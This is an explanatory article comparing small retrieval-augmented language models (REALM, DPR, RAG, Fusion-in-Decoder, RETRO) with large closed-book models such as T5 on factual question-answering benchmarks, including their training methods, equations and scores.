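# Small language models with retrieval versus large models without it on factual questions

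## Two ways to answer a factual question, and how they are compared

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on large collections of documents, and it can then answer many factual questions without looking anything up. A model used this way is called a closed-book model. A retrieval-augmented or open-book model receives the question together with relevant text found by a search. The names come from exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the closed-book model to a student who has to memorise everything beforehand, and the open-book system to one who may bring the textbook.

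The choice matters mostly for cost and upkeep. A closed-book model generally has to be larger to cover more facts, and large models are expensive to train and run. A retrieval-augmented model can draw its facts from documents that people can read, correct and replace. Since 2020, small models with retrieval have repeatedly matched or beaten closed-book models tens of times their size in experiments. Researchers still disagree about how widely this result holds.

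### One question, two routes

The question "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" comes from real Google searches and is part of a standard test set. The expected answer is "Zone Improvement Plan".

A closed-book model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in these layers are called parameters, or weights, and a model is "small" or "large" depending on how many it has. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. During training, an automatic procedure adjusted the parameters slightly whenever the model predicted text badly. If enough training documents spelled out what "ZIP" stands for, these adjustments make "Zone" the likely first word of the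 answer. Facts that a model can produce this way are its parametric knowledge. No single parameter holds the meaning of "ZIP", and Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) argued in *REALM* that this makes it hard to determine what a network stores, or where.

The open-book route has more parts. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) built one such system, ORQA, in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They split the English Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages of at most 288 word pieces each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers, and an index stored the vectors so they could be searched quickly. The passages and the index together form the datastore.

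When the zip question arrives, a second network turns it into 128 numbers as well. The retriever then looks for the passages that score highest against it, where the score of passage *b* for question *q* is the inner product of the two vectors:

score(*b*, *q*) = *h*<sub>q</sub> · *h*<sub>b</sub>

A passage's score is the sum of the products obtained by multiplying the two lists position by position. Training adjusts the networks so that passages likely to contain the answer get high scores. Only the five highest-scoring passages go to the reader, the component that produces the answer. ORQA's reader scores short stretches of text in those passages and copies out the highest-scoring one.

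A reader can also write its answer freely. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) joined the top passage to the question and had an ordinary language model continue from there, without retraining it.

A closed-book model fails when it has not learned the fact well enough in training to recall it. An open-book system can fail because the retriever returns the wrong passages, or because the reader gets the wrong answer from the right ones. A passage can also contain the answer string without answering the question. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has. The answer is seven, but the word also appears in a Wikipedia sentence that lists Alabama among seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods, which is no help in answering the question.

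### The T5 experiment

Before 2020, the closed-book approach looked unpromising. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions set. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) compares this with the 1.0% scored by always giving the most common answer for each question type ("who", "what" or "where").

Roberts and colleagues had much more success with T5, a family of Google models trained largely by filling gaps in web text. They fine-tuned T5 at four sizes, meaning that they continued its training on a narrower task. The model was given a question with a short label in front and trained to produce the answer without any document. The table gives exact match, the share of answers that equal a reference answer, ignoring trivial differences. Parameter counts for the two smallest models come from Guu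 and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 223 million | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 738 million | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 34.5 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 36.6 | 60.5 |

Scores rose with each increase in model size, but how much they rose depended heavily on the question set. A fiftyfold increase in parameters added only 7.5 points on Natural Questions, compared with 21 on TriviaQA.

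The last row shows that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model has stored. Roberts and colleagues first gave T5 more training on Wikipedia, where the answers to Natural Questions lie, but this had almost no effect. They suspected that the web text T5 had already been trained on contained plenty of Wikipedia. They then trained it for 100,000 more steps on Wikipedia sentences with a name or a date blanked out, which raised its TriviaQA score by 10.4 points without adding parameters.

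With that extra training, the 11-billion-parameter model beat every open-book system in the comparison on TriviaQA, where the best of them scored 57.9. On Natural Questions, it stayed well behind the best retrieval score of the time, 41.5. ORQA, with about 330 million parameters (not counting its 13 million passages), had already scored 33.3 on Natural Questions, roughly a point below a plain T5 with more than thirty times as many parameters.

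### The question sets

Four collections of questions carry much of the later argument.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of real queries, eight words or longer, that several people had typed into Google. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page and marked the answer if the page had one. Comparisons of closed-book and open-book systems use a version by Lee and colleagues, who discarded the pages and kept only answers of at most five tokens. This version has 3,610 test questions, scored by exact match.

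Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from some 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts, which they collected from 14 quiz websites. They gathered web and Wikipedia pages containing the answers only afterwards. They scored responses by exact match and by word overlap, which is more lenient, and accepted any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for an answer.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made by inserting facts from Wikidata, a public database, into handwritten templates. There is one template for each of 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Each question includes the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page as a measure of popularity, so that one can compare well-known subjects with obscure ones. An answer counts as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere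 in it.

SimpleQA, described by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, was designed to be harder. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. The team kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong and a second trainer independently gave the same reference answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The team estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

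Who wrote the questions affects the results. A quiz writer already knows the answer and tends to include hints in the question. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood (Ozcot). These extra words help a retriever that matches words. When Lee and colleagues replaced ORQA's trained retriever with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, the score fell from 33.3 to 26.5 on Natural Questions but rose from 45.0 to 47.1 on TriviaQA.

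All four question sets are also tied to Wikipedia. Annotators marked the answers to Natural Questions on Wikipedia pages. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. PopQA comes from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, and SimpleQA's trainers used Wikipedia as a source for about 3,500 questions. A system with Wikipedia as its datastore therefore usually has the answer available to retrieve. This favours retrieval, and a company searching its own incomplete files may not have the same advantage.

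### What exact match misses

Standard exact match scoring converts the model's answer and the reference to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two are identical. For the zip question, it accepts "the Zone Improvement Plan." but rejects "It stands for Zone Improvement Plan", which a human marker would accept.

Exact-match scoring tends to penalize closed-book models more than retrieval systems. A retrieval system that copies its answer from Wikipedia tends to match the wording of the reference answer, which an annotator also took from Wikipedia, whereas a closed-book model composes its own wording. Roberts and colleagues checked their closed-book model's answers on Natural Questions by hand and estimated its real accuracy at over 57%, some twenty points above the official score. The correction is plausible, but they applied it only to their own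 model. The 57% cannot be compared with another system's exact-match score of 41.5, because checking by hand would presumably have raised that score too.

The metric can also be too generous. In the cut-down Natural Questions, "Ringo Starr" earns full credit as an answer to "Who are the members of the Beatles?", because an answer only has to match one of the references. The references also contain mistakes. Four experts who reviewed a sample of the original short answers for Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged 16% of them wrong. Small gaps on this test may therefore not reflect real differences in accuracy, though gaps of ten points are more reliable if the systems phrase their answers in the same way.

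A deeper limitation is that exact match measures only accuracy, the share of all questions a system gets right, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a confident wrong answer. Factual reliability is broader and covers how often the system is right when it answers, how often it is wrong, and whether it abstains (declines to answer) when it should.

The ranking of two models can depend on whether accuracy is measured over all questions or only those attempted. Wei and colleagues tested two 2024 models on SimpleQA and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted almost every question and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude declined 35.0% and got 36.1% wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o about 38.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, since the trainers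 had picked questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which a ranking by exact match doesn't account for.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that retrieval can replace parameters because, as Guu and colleagues argued, storing more facts in the weights takes ever-larger networks, while a datastore keeps them in plain text outside the model. Others hold that parameters are still needed, and can point to T5, which answered a good share of questions without consulting any text and improved each time it grew. A third view, proposed in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, is that the model should answer questions about well-known subjects from its parameters and search only for obscure ones.

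## The case for retrieval: REALM and RAG against an 11-billion-parameter model

The case for replacing parameters with retrieval rests on the storage limit that Guu and colleagues described. A network has to grow to hold more facts, whereas a text collection can grow while the network stays the same size. People can also inspect and change the text. Guu and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the facts in the text collection and training a network to find and use them.

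In 2020, Guu and colleagues at Google built REALM, and a team led from Facebook built RAG. Both retrieval systems beat T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter closed-book model, on Natural Questions. REALM had about 1/34 as many parameters as T5-11B, and RAG had about 1/18 as many.

### How REALM works

REALM has the same three networks as ORQA: one for questions, one for passages and a reader. All three start from BERT, a Google model with about 110 million parameters that was trained to fill in blanked-out words, so REALM has about 330 million parameters in total.

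The training data give the right answer to each question but not the passage that supports it. REALM therefore treats the passage as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity, and takes every possible passage into account. For an input *x*, a correct output *y* and a passage *z*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*)

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the retriever picks passage *z*, and *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) is the probability that the reader produces the right output after reading it. Multiplying the two for each passage and adding the products gives the system's overall probability of producing the right output. Training is meant to raise this probability, which is called the marginal likelihood.

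The retriever's probabilities come from the inner product *f*(*x*, *z*) of the two vectors:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp *f*(*x*, *z*) / Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> exp *f*(*x*, *z′*)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

ORQA already learned in roughly this way from questions and answers. REALM added a long pre-training stage on ordinary text before the training on questions. In this stage, *x* is a sentence with a gap, such as "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", and *y* is the missing word. The retriever fetches passages that might help, and the reader fills the gap. Nobody has to write questions for this, so there is plenty of material. REALM pre-trained for 200,000 steps of 512 sentences each.

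Running the reader on all 13 million passages for every sentence would take too much computation, so REALM sums over only the *k* passages with the highest retrieval probability. This is a reasonable approximation if nearly all the others have a probability close to zero. In pre-training, *k* was eight, including an empty "null document" that can be credited when filling a gap needs no outside knowledge.

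Finding the top passages quickly requires an index of precomputed passage vectors, but every training step changes the network that produces those vectors, so the index goes out of date. Guu and colleagues trained the networks in one job while a parallel job re-encoded all the passages with a recent copy and replaced the index about every 500 steps. REALM used the slightly outdated index only to select the eight candidates, then recalculated their probabilities with the current network.

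A model can fill many gaps from grammar alone ("the currency ___ the UK"), and these don't help train a retriever. REALM therefore blanks out only names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", a method called salient span masking. It also excludes the sentence's source passage from retrieval, because otherwise the retriever would learn to look for exact copies.

Training is also hard to start, because an untrained retriever returns irrelevant passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal for improving. REALM avoids this by first training the retriever on the Inverse Cloze Task, which comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (ORQA). The task takes a sentence out of a passage and trains the retriever to pick the passage it came from. For example, the retriever has to match a sentence about animals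 that are slower than horses but have great stamina to a passage about zebras, a word the sentence never uses. In one case out of ten, the sentence stays in the passage so that the retriever also learns the value of matching words. Always removing the sentence lowered ORQA's final score on Natural Questions by almost 10 points.

### Why the training favours useful passages

Nothing in the formula for *p*(*y* | *x*) mentions relevance, yet maximising it teaches the retriever to find relevant text. The derivation is short. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the retriever's parameters, the direction in which to change them to increase a quantity fastest. Only *p*(*z* | *x*) depends on those parameters, so

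∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> [*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)] · ∇*p*(*z* | *x*)

Replacing ∇*p*(*z* | *x*) with *p*(*z* | *x*) ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) and applying Bayes' rule turns this into

∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z* | *y*, *x*) · ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*)

where *p*(*z* | *y*, *x*) is the probability of passage *z* once the right output is known. From the definition of the retriever, ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) equals ∇*f*(*x*, *z*) minus the average of ∇*f* over all passages, weighted by their retrieval probabilities. Substituting that and collecting terms gives

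∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *r*(*z*) · ∇*f*(*x*, *z*)

*r*(*z*) = [*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) − 1] · *p*(*z* | *x*)

The multiplier *r*(*z*) is positive exactly when the reader does better with passage *z* than on average. Training raises the scores of such passages and lowers the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever has three passages for the sentence about the United Kingdom's currency, and the right word is "pound".

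| Passage about | Score *f* | Retrieval probability | Probability of "pound" after reading | Product | *r*(*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UK Parliament | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Sterling | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | +0.50 |
| The currency of Peru | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

The products add up to 0.30, the system's overall probability of producing "pound". The passage on sterling ranks below the one on Parliament, but the reader does much better with it than 0.30, so its multiplier is (0.80/0.30 − 1) × 0.30 = 0.50. If one simply adds each multiplier to its score, the retrieval probabilities become 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17. Sterling now ranks first, and the overall probability rises to about 0.43 without any change in the reader. (Real training changes the networks' parameters rather than individual scores, so one step shifts the scores of many passages.)

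Guu and colleagues also considered the limiting case in which one passage makes the right output certain and every other passage makes it impossible. The gradient is then the same as if a person had labelled that passage as correct. The system in effect produces its own labels, although they are only as good as the reader's predictions.

In one example from the trained system, the missing word is in a sentence about constructing an equilateral triangle with straightedge and compass, which ends "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT alone gave the correct word, "Fermat", a probability of about 10<sup>−14</sup>. With a passage on the 257-sided polygon, which mentions that 257 is a Fermat prime, REALM's reader gave it a probability of 1.0. Summed over all eight candidate passages, the probability was 0.129, because the retriever had spread its probability over passages that helped less.

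### REALM's results

After pre-training, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM on questions and answers. They built the index once and kept the passage vectors fixed, but continued training the network that encodes the question. The reader copied its answer from the top five passages.

REALM scored 39.2 on the Natural Questions test set after pre-training on Wikipedia sentences, and 40.4 after pre-training on news articles. T5-11B scored 34.5. ORQA, which has the same number of parameters as REALM and was fine-tuned the same way, scored 33.3, so REALM's gain of six or seven points over ORQA came from pre-training.

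Guu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. They ran these experiments on the development set, a separate batch of questions, so the scores differ a little from the test results. The last column shows the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the top five passages before fine-tuning.

| Version | Exact match | Answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
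| REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA's retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| REALM with random stretches blanked out | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| REALM with random tokens blanked out | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| REALM with an index 30 times as stale | 28.7 | 15.1 |

The better retriever alone provided most of the benefit, bringing ORQA's reader to within a point of the full system. The gain over ORQA also depended on engineering details. Masking random tokens removed almost all of it, and refreshing the index too rarely made the system worse than ORQA.

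REALM's lead over closed-book models did not hold on every dataset. On WebQuestions, a smaller set built from Google's search suggestions with answers from the Freebase database, REALM scored 40.7 against 37.4 for T5-11B. But Roberts and colleagues gave T5-11B extra training, using REALM's masking method and Wikipedia sentences, which raised its WebQuestions score to 44.7, above REALM's. REALM kept its lead on Natural Questions. A later version of the T5 paper reports lower figures for the same model, 34.8 on Natural Questions and 40.8 on WebQuestions, but it also includes a variant of similar size that scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, still above REALM.

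The episode also casts some doubt on the claim that a network must be larger to cover more facts. *Studying Strategically* (2020) compared the benefit of masking names and dates with the benefit of growing T5 from 3 to 11 billion parameters, which it put at only 7%. It suggested that the choice of what to mask could matter more than size.

### Dense passage retrieval

REALM needed a lot of machinery to train a retriever without labelled passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried using the labels. Their retriever, DPR, has two BERT networks and the same inner-product score, here written sim. For each training question *q* they took one passage *p*<sup>+</sup> that answers it and several passages *p*<sup>−</sup> that do not, and minimised

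−log [ exp sim(*q*, *p*<sup>+</sup>) / (exp sim(*q*, *p*<sup>+</sup>) + Σ exp sim(*q*, *p*<sup>−</sup>)) ]

This loss falls as the right passage's score rises above the others. Obtaining wrong passages takes little extra computation, because in a batch of 128 questions, each with its own right passage, the other 127 passages serve as wrong ones for any given question. Karpukhin and colleagues also added one difficult wrong passage per question, which BM25 ranks highly because it shares words with the question but which lacks the answer. This raised the share of development questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

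On the Natural Questions test set, DPR's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. DPR's vectors can connect words with similar meanings. For "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", the useful passage describes an actor who played "the villain Sauron", which a keyword search would have trouble finding. DPR outperformed BM25 after training on only 1,000 questions.

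Combined with a separately trained reader, DPR scored 41.5 on Natural Questions, slightly above REALM and without REALM's pre-training. Training the retriever and reader together, as ORQA does, gave a lower score of 39.8. These results weaken the argument for REALM's more elaborate method, but not the argument for retrieval. DPR also had two advantages over REALM. Annotators had already marked the right passages in Natural Questions, and DPR's reader could use 50 passages while REALM's used five. Neither advantage mattered much. Replacing the marked passages with the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer lowered retrieval accuracy by only about one point, and the system still scored 40.8 with ten passages.

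### RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined DPR with a reader that writes its answers instead of copying them from the retrieved passages. The reader is BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model pretrained to restore corrupted text. The datastore is the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

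RAG comes in two versions. Both add up probabilities over the top *k* passages, but at different points. Let *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the tokens of the answer, and *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> the tokens before position *i*. RAG-Sequence supposes that a single passage supports the whole answer:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z* | *x*) · Π<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>)

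RAG-Token adds up over the passages afresh for each token:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Π<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>)

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token differ when an answer needs facts from two passages. For example, an answer might have two tokens and draw on two equally likely passages. With one passage, the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and with the other passage these are reversed. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Short factual answers rarely need facts from two passages, and the two versions score about the same on them.

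Like REALM, RAG is trained to maximise the marginal likelihood, with no label for the right passage. Lewis and colleagues kept DPR's passage network and index fixed and trained only the question network and BART, so they did not have to keep rebuilding the index as REALM does. They report 626 million trainable parameters for RAG, but that total includes 110 million in the passage network, which they did not train. It also leaves out the 15.3 billion numbers in the index.

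The table shows exact-match scores on the test sets. TriviaQA has two columns because open-book research and the T5 paper used different test questions. CuratedTrec is a small set of real queries to older search engines.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, usual open-book test | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 34.5 | – | 50.1 | 37.4 | – |
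| T5-11B, extra training on names and dates | 36.6 | – | 60.5 | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | – | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR with its own reader | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

Against the stronger T5, RAG's best version led by 7.9 points on Natural Questions and 7.5 on TriviaQA. Its lead on WebQuestions was 0.8 points, or about 16 of 2,032 questions, which is too small to show that RAG was better. RAG also had an advantage on WebQuestions because Lewis and colleagues started from the model they had already trained on Natural Questions. Nobody had run T5 on CuratedTrec. T5-Large, the T5 model closest to RAG in size, scored below 30 on Natural Questions, about 15 points behind RAG.

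Retrieval was already ahead on TriviaQA before RAG. The two TriviaQA columns report different tests, so T5-11B's 60.5 can't be compared directly with DPR's 57.9. T5-11B's score is from the Wikipedia test, which is easier, since RAG-Sequence scored 11 points higher on it than on the usual open-book questions. In the later version of their paper, Roberts and colleagues report 51.0 for the same T5 model on the usual questions, seven points behind DPR.

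Lewis and colleagues also measured how much the trained retriever contributed. On the Natural Questions development set, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0. It scored 41.2 when DPR was frozen instead of trained further, and 31.8 when BM25 replaced DPR. Most of the benefit of learned retrieval came from DPR's earlier training on labelled passages, and learning from the answers added about three points. Training the retriever this way failed in early trials on story writing, where the retriever began returning the same passages for every input and BART learned to ignore them. The team suspected that story writing requires less factual knowledge, or that the length of the stories made the training signal less informative.

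RAG also relied on parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero on these. When RAG-Token wrote quiz clues about Hemingway in another test, it relied on a particular passage to begin the title "The Sun Also Rises", but did not depend on any one passage to finish it. BART could complete the title on its own from the first two words.

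### Replacing the datastore

Guu and colleagues also promised that REALM's facts would be easy to change. They gave it the sentence "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver". With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which had no page on the company, REALM could not fill in the surname. When they swapped in a copy from January 2020, it produced "Lawrence" without further training. But with both copies it named Thatcher as prime minister of the United Kingdom. They suggested that REALM's reader component had memorised her name because it appears so often in Wikipedia.

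Lewis and colleagues tested this more systematically by asking RAG who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or lower. Changing the text changed the answers, which supports the case for keeping facts outside the model, although RAG still got about three in ten wrong with the matching index.

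### What REALM's training had left undone

Researchers kept the marginal likelihood but changed how they trained with it. *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) reports substantial gains over RAG from also training the passage network and using T5 as the reader. REALM's reader works from one passage at a time, whereas the one in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever* (2021) combines several when it writes an answer. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) still maximises the same quantity, using an extra retriever that is given the correct answer during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the approach's main difficulties as periodic re-indexing, a signal from only the top few passages, and instability without a pre-trained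 retriever, all of which Guu and colleagues had met in 2020.

REALM could exceed its published score without any change to the model's design. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, found that it was "significantly undertrained" during fine-tuning, which had used one question at a time on a single graphics card. When they repeated that procedure, REALM scored 39.4 on Natural Questions. Using batches of 16 questions, an exact search instead of an approximate one, and ten passages for the reader instead of five raised the score to 42.8. Adding passages marked by human annotators raised it to 43.2. Letting the finished system read 100 passages per question raised it to 44.8, level with RAG and about ten points above the original figure for T5-11B.

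Balachandran and colleagues also found that many of the original REALM's errors occurred after the retriever had found the answer. On the development set, the top five passages contained the answer string for about 63% of questions, but the reader extracted the right answer for only about 36%. A perfect reader would not close the whole gap, because some of those passages will have contained the string by accident.

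## The case for retrieval at larger scale: RETRO, Atlas and web search

REALM and RAG had beaten a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters, but closed-book models soon grew far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and Google's PaLM (2022) had 540 billion. These models also did not need fine-tuning. With few-shot prompting, they could answer a new question when given a few dozen sample questions and answers in their input. Supporters of retrieval now had to show that small systems could match models fifty times their size, preferably without thousands of training questions.

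### Reading a hundred passages together

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced an improved reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, that draws on all the passages at once. REALM's reader looked at one passage at a time, and RAG ran its reader separately on each passage and then added up the probabilities.

The reader is a T5 model, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into a list of vectors, one per token. The decoder generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with the largest weights on those most relevant to the next token. Fusion-in-Decoder attaches the question to each passage and encodes each pair separately. It then joins the resulting lists of vectors end to end, so the decoder can attend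 to every passage.

Encoding the passages separately saves a lot of computation, because the encoder's attention compares every token in its input with every other token. A hundred passages of 250 tokens, joined into one text of 25,000 tokens, would require 625 million comparisons in each layer. Encoding them separately requires 100 × 250², or 6.25 million. However, the encoder then can't relate one passage to another, so the decoder must combine the information from all of them.

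A Fusion-in-Decoder model with 770 million parameters scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, using DPR to retrieve 100 passages per question. RAG had scored 44.5, and the best closed-book T5, with 11 billion parameters, had scored 36.6. The Fusion-in-Decoder model still scored 44.1 with BM25 in place of DPR. GPT-3 scored 29.9, but that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval, since GPT-3 was given a few dozen examples while Izacard and Grave fine-tuned their model on the full training set.

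Going from 10 to 100 passages raised the score of the smaller, 220-million-parameter version by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, whereas models that copy their answers from the passages tend to stop improving at 10 to 20. The model also needed training with many passages to use them well. When Izacard and Grave trained it with five passages per question and tested it with 100, it scored 37.8 on the development set, compared with 46.5 when it was trained with 100. A short extra round of training with 100 passages raised the lower score to 45.0.

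### RETRO: searching while writing

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced RETRO in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. It is a general language model that consults a datastore repeatedly as it writes any kind of text. They reasoned that larger models do better because they perform more computation on each token and memorise more of their training text, and that a datastore could provide the memory without the extra computation.

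DeepMind split RETRO's text collection into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT converts each chunk into a vector, and the datastore holds that vector together with the chunk and the 64 tokens that follow it. The continuation is useful because RETRO predicts what comes next, and what came next in a similar document is often a good clue.

RETRO also divides its own text into 64-token chunks. For each chunk *C* it finds the stored chunks *N* whose vectors are closest, where the distance is

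*d*(*C*, *N*) = ‖BERT(*C*) − BERT(*N*)‖²

BERT's parameters stay frozen, so the stored vectors never go out of date and RETRO avoids the repeated re-encoding that REALM needed. The team could also look up the neighbours of every training chunk in advance. As in REALM, they excluded neighbours that came from the document the model was learning to predict.

A chunk's neighbours can only help with text that comes after it, because RETRO has to finish the chunk before it can search for similar ones. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t*, and that position falls in chunk *u*, training maximises

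Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, neighbours of *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>*u*−1</sub>)

RETRO predicts the first 64 tokens without help from retrieval. For tokens 65 to 128, it can use the neighbours retrieved for the first chunk, and so on. When it generates text, it runs a new search every 64 tokens, and each search takes about 10 milliseconds.

The retrieved text enters the model through what Borgeaud and colleagues call chunked cross-attention. A small two-layer encoder converts the neighbours of the previous chunk into a list of vectors *E*. In about every third layer of the main model, each token's vector *h* then picks up information from that list:

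CA(*h*, *E*) = softmax(*E K Q*<sup>⊤</sup> *h*) *E V*

*K*, *Q* and *V* are matrices learned in training. The product in brackets scores each neighbour token's relevance to *h*, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the result is a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors. Each token attends only to the neighbours of the chunk just before it. Information from earlier neighbours still reaches it through the ordinary attention between tokens in the text. RETRO encodes each neighbour separately, as Fusion-in-Decoder does with passages. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), which describes a reimplementation of RETRO, gives the same reason for this, that the computation needed for attention rises with the square of the text's length.

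Storing chunks instead of single tokens keeps the index manageable. An earlier method, kNN-LM, stored one vector per token and needed 15 terabytes for Wikipedia, compared with 215 gigabytes for RETRO. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) calls chunk-wise retrieval a fundamental reason for RETRO's success, because it makes a datastore of trillions of tokens possible. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion when tested.

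The extra parts bring a 7-billion-parameter model to only 7.5 billion. Borgeaud and colleagues also added them to a finished closed-book model. They froze its original weights and trained only the new parts, using 3% as many text sequences as the original training. The converted model did almost as well as one trained with retrieval from the start.

### Predicting text and answering questions

Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO mainly on how well it predicts text. They measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a test document using the model's predictions. Encoding a token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2 and three bits if the probability was 1/8, so a lower figure means better predictions.

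On the Pile, a collection of test sets covering many kinds of writing, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO beat two much larger closed-book models on most of the sets: Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion. The paper's best-known claim is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters, but the team never compared the two directly, because Jurassic-1 and Gopher had already beaten GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. Retrieval did not help on mathematics problems or on chat logs from a technical support channel. Some of RETRO's advantage elsewhere came from overlap between the test text and its datastore, though retrieval still helped on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the datastore.

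RETRO was less impressive at answering questions. After fine-tuning, it scored 45.5 on Natural Questions, compared with 30.4 for a closed-book model of about the same size. Retrieval clearly helped, but Fusion-in-Decoder had scored 51.4 with about a tenth as many parameters.

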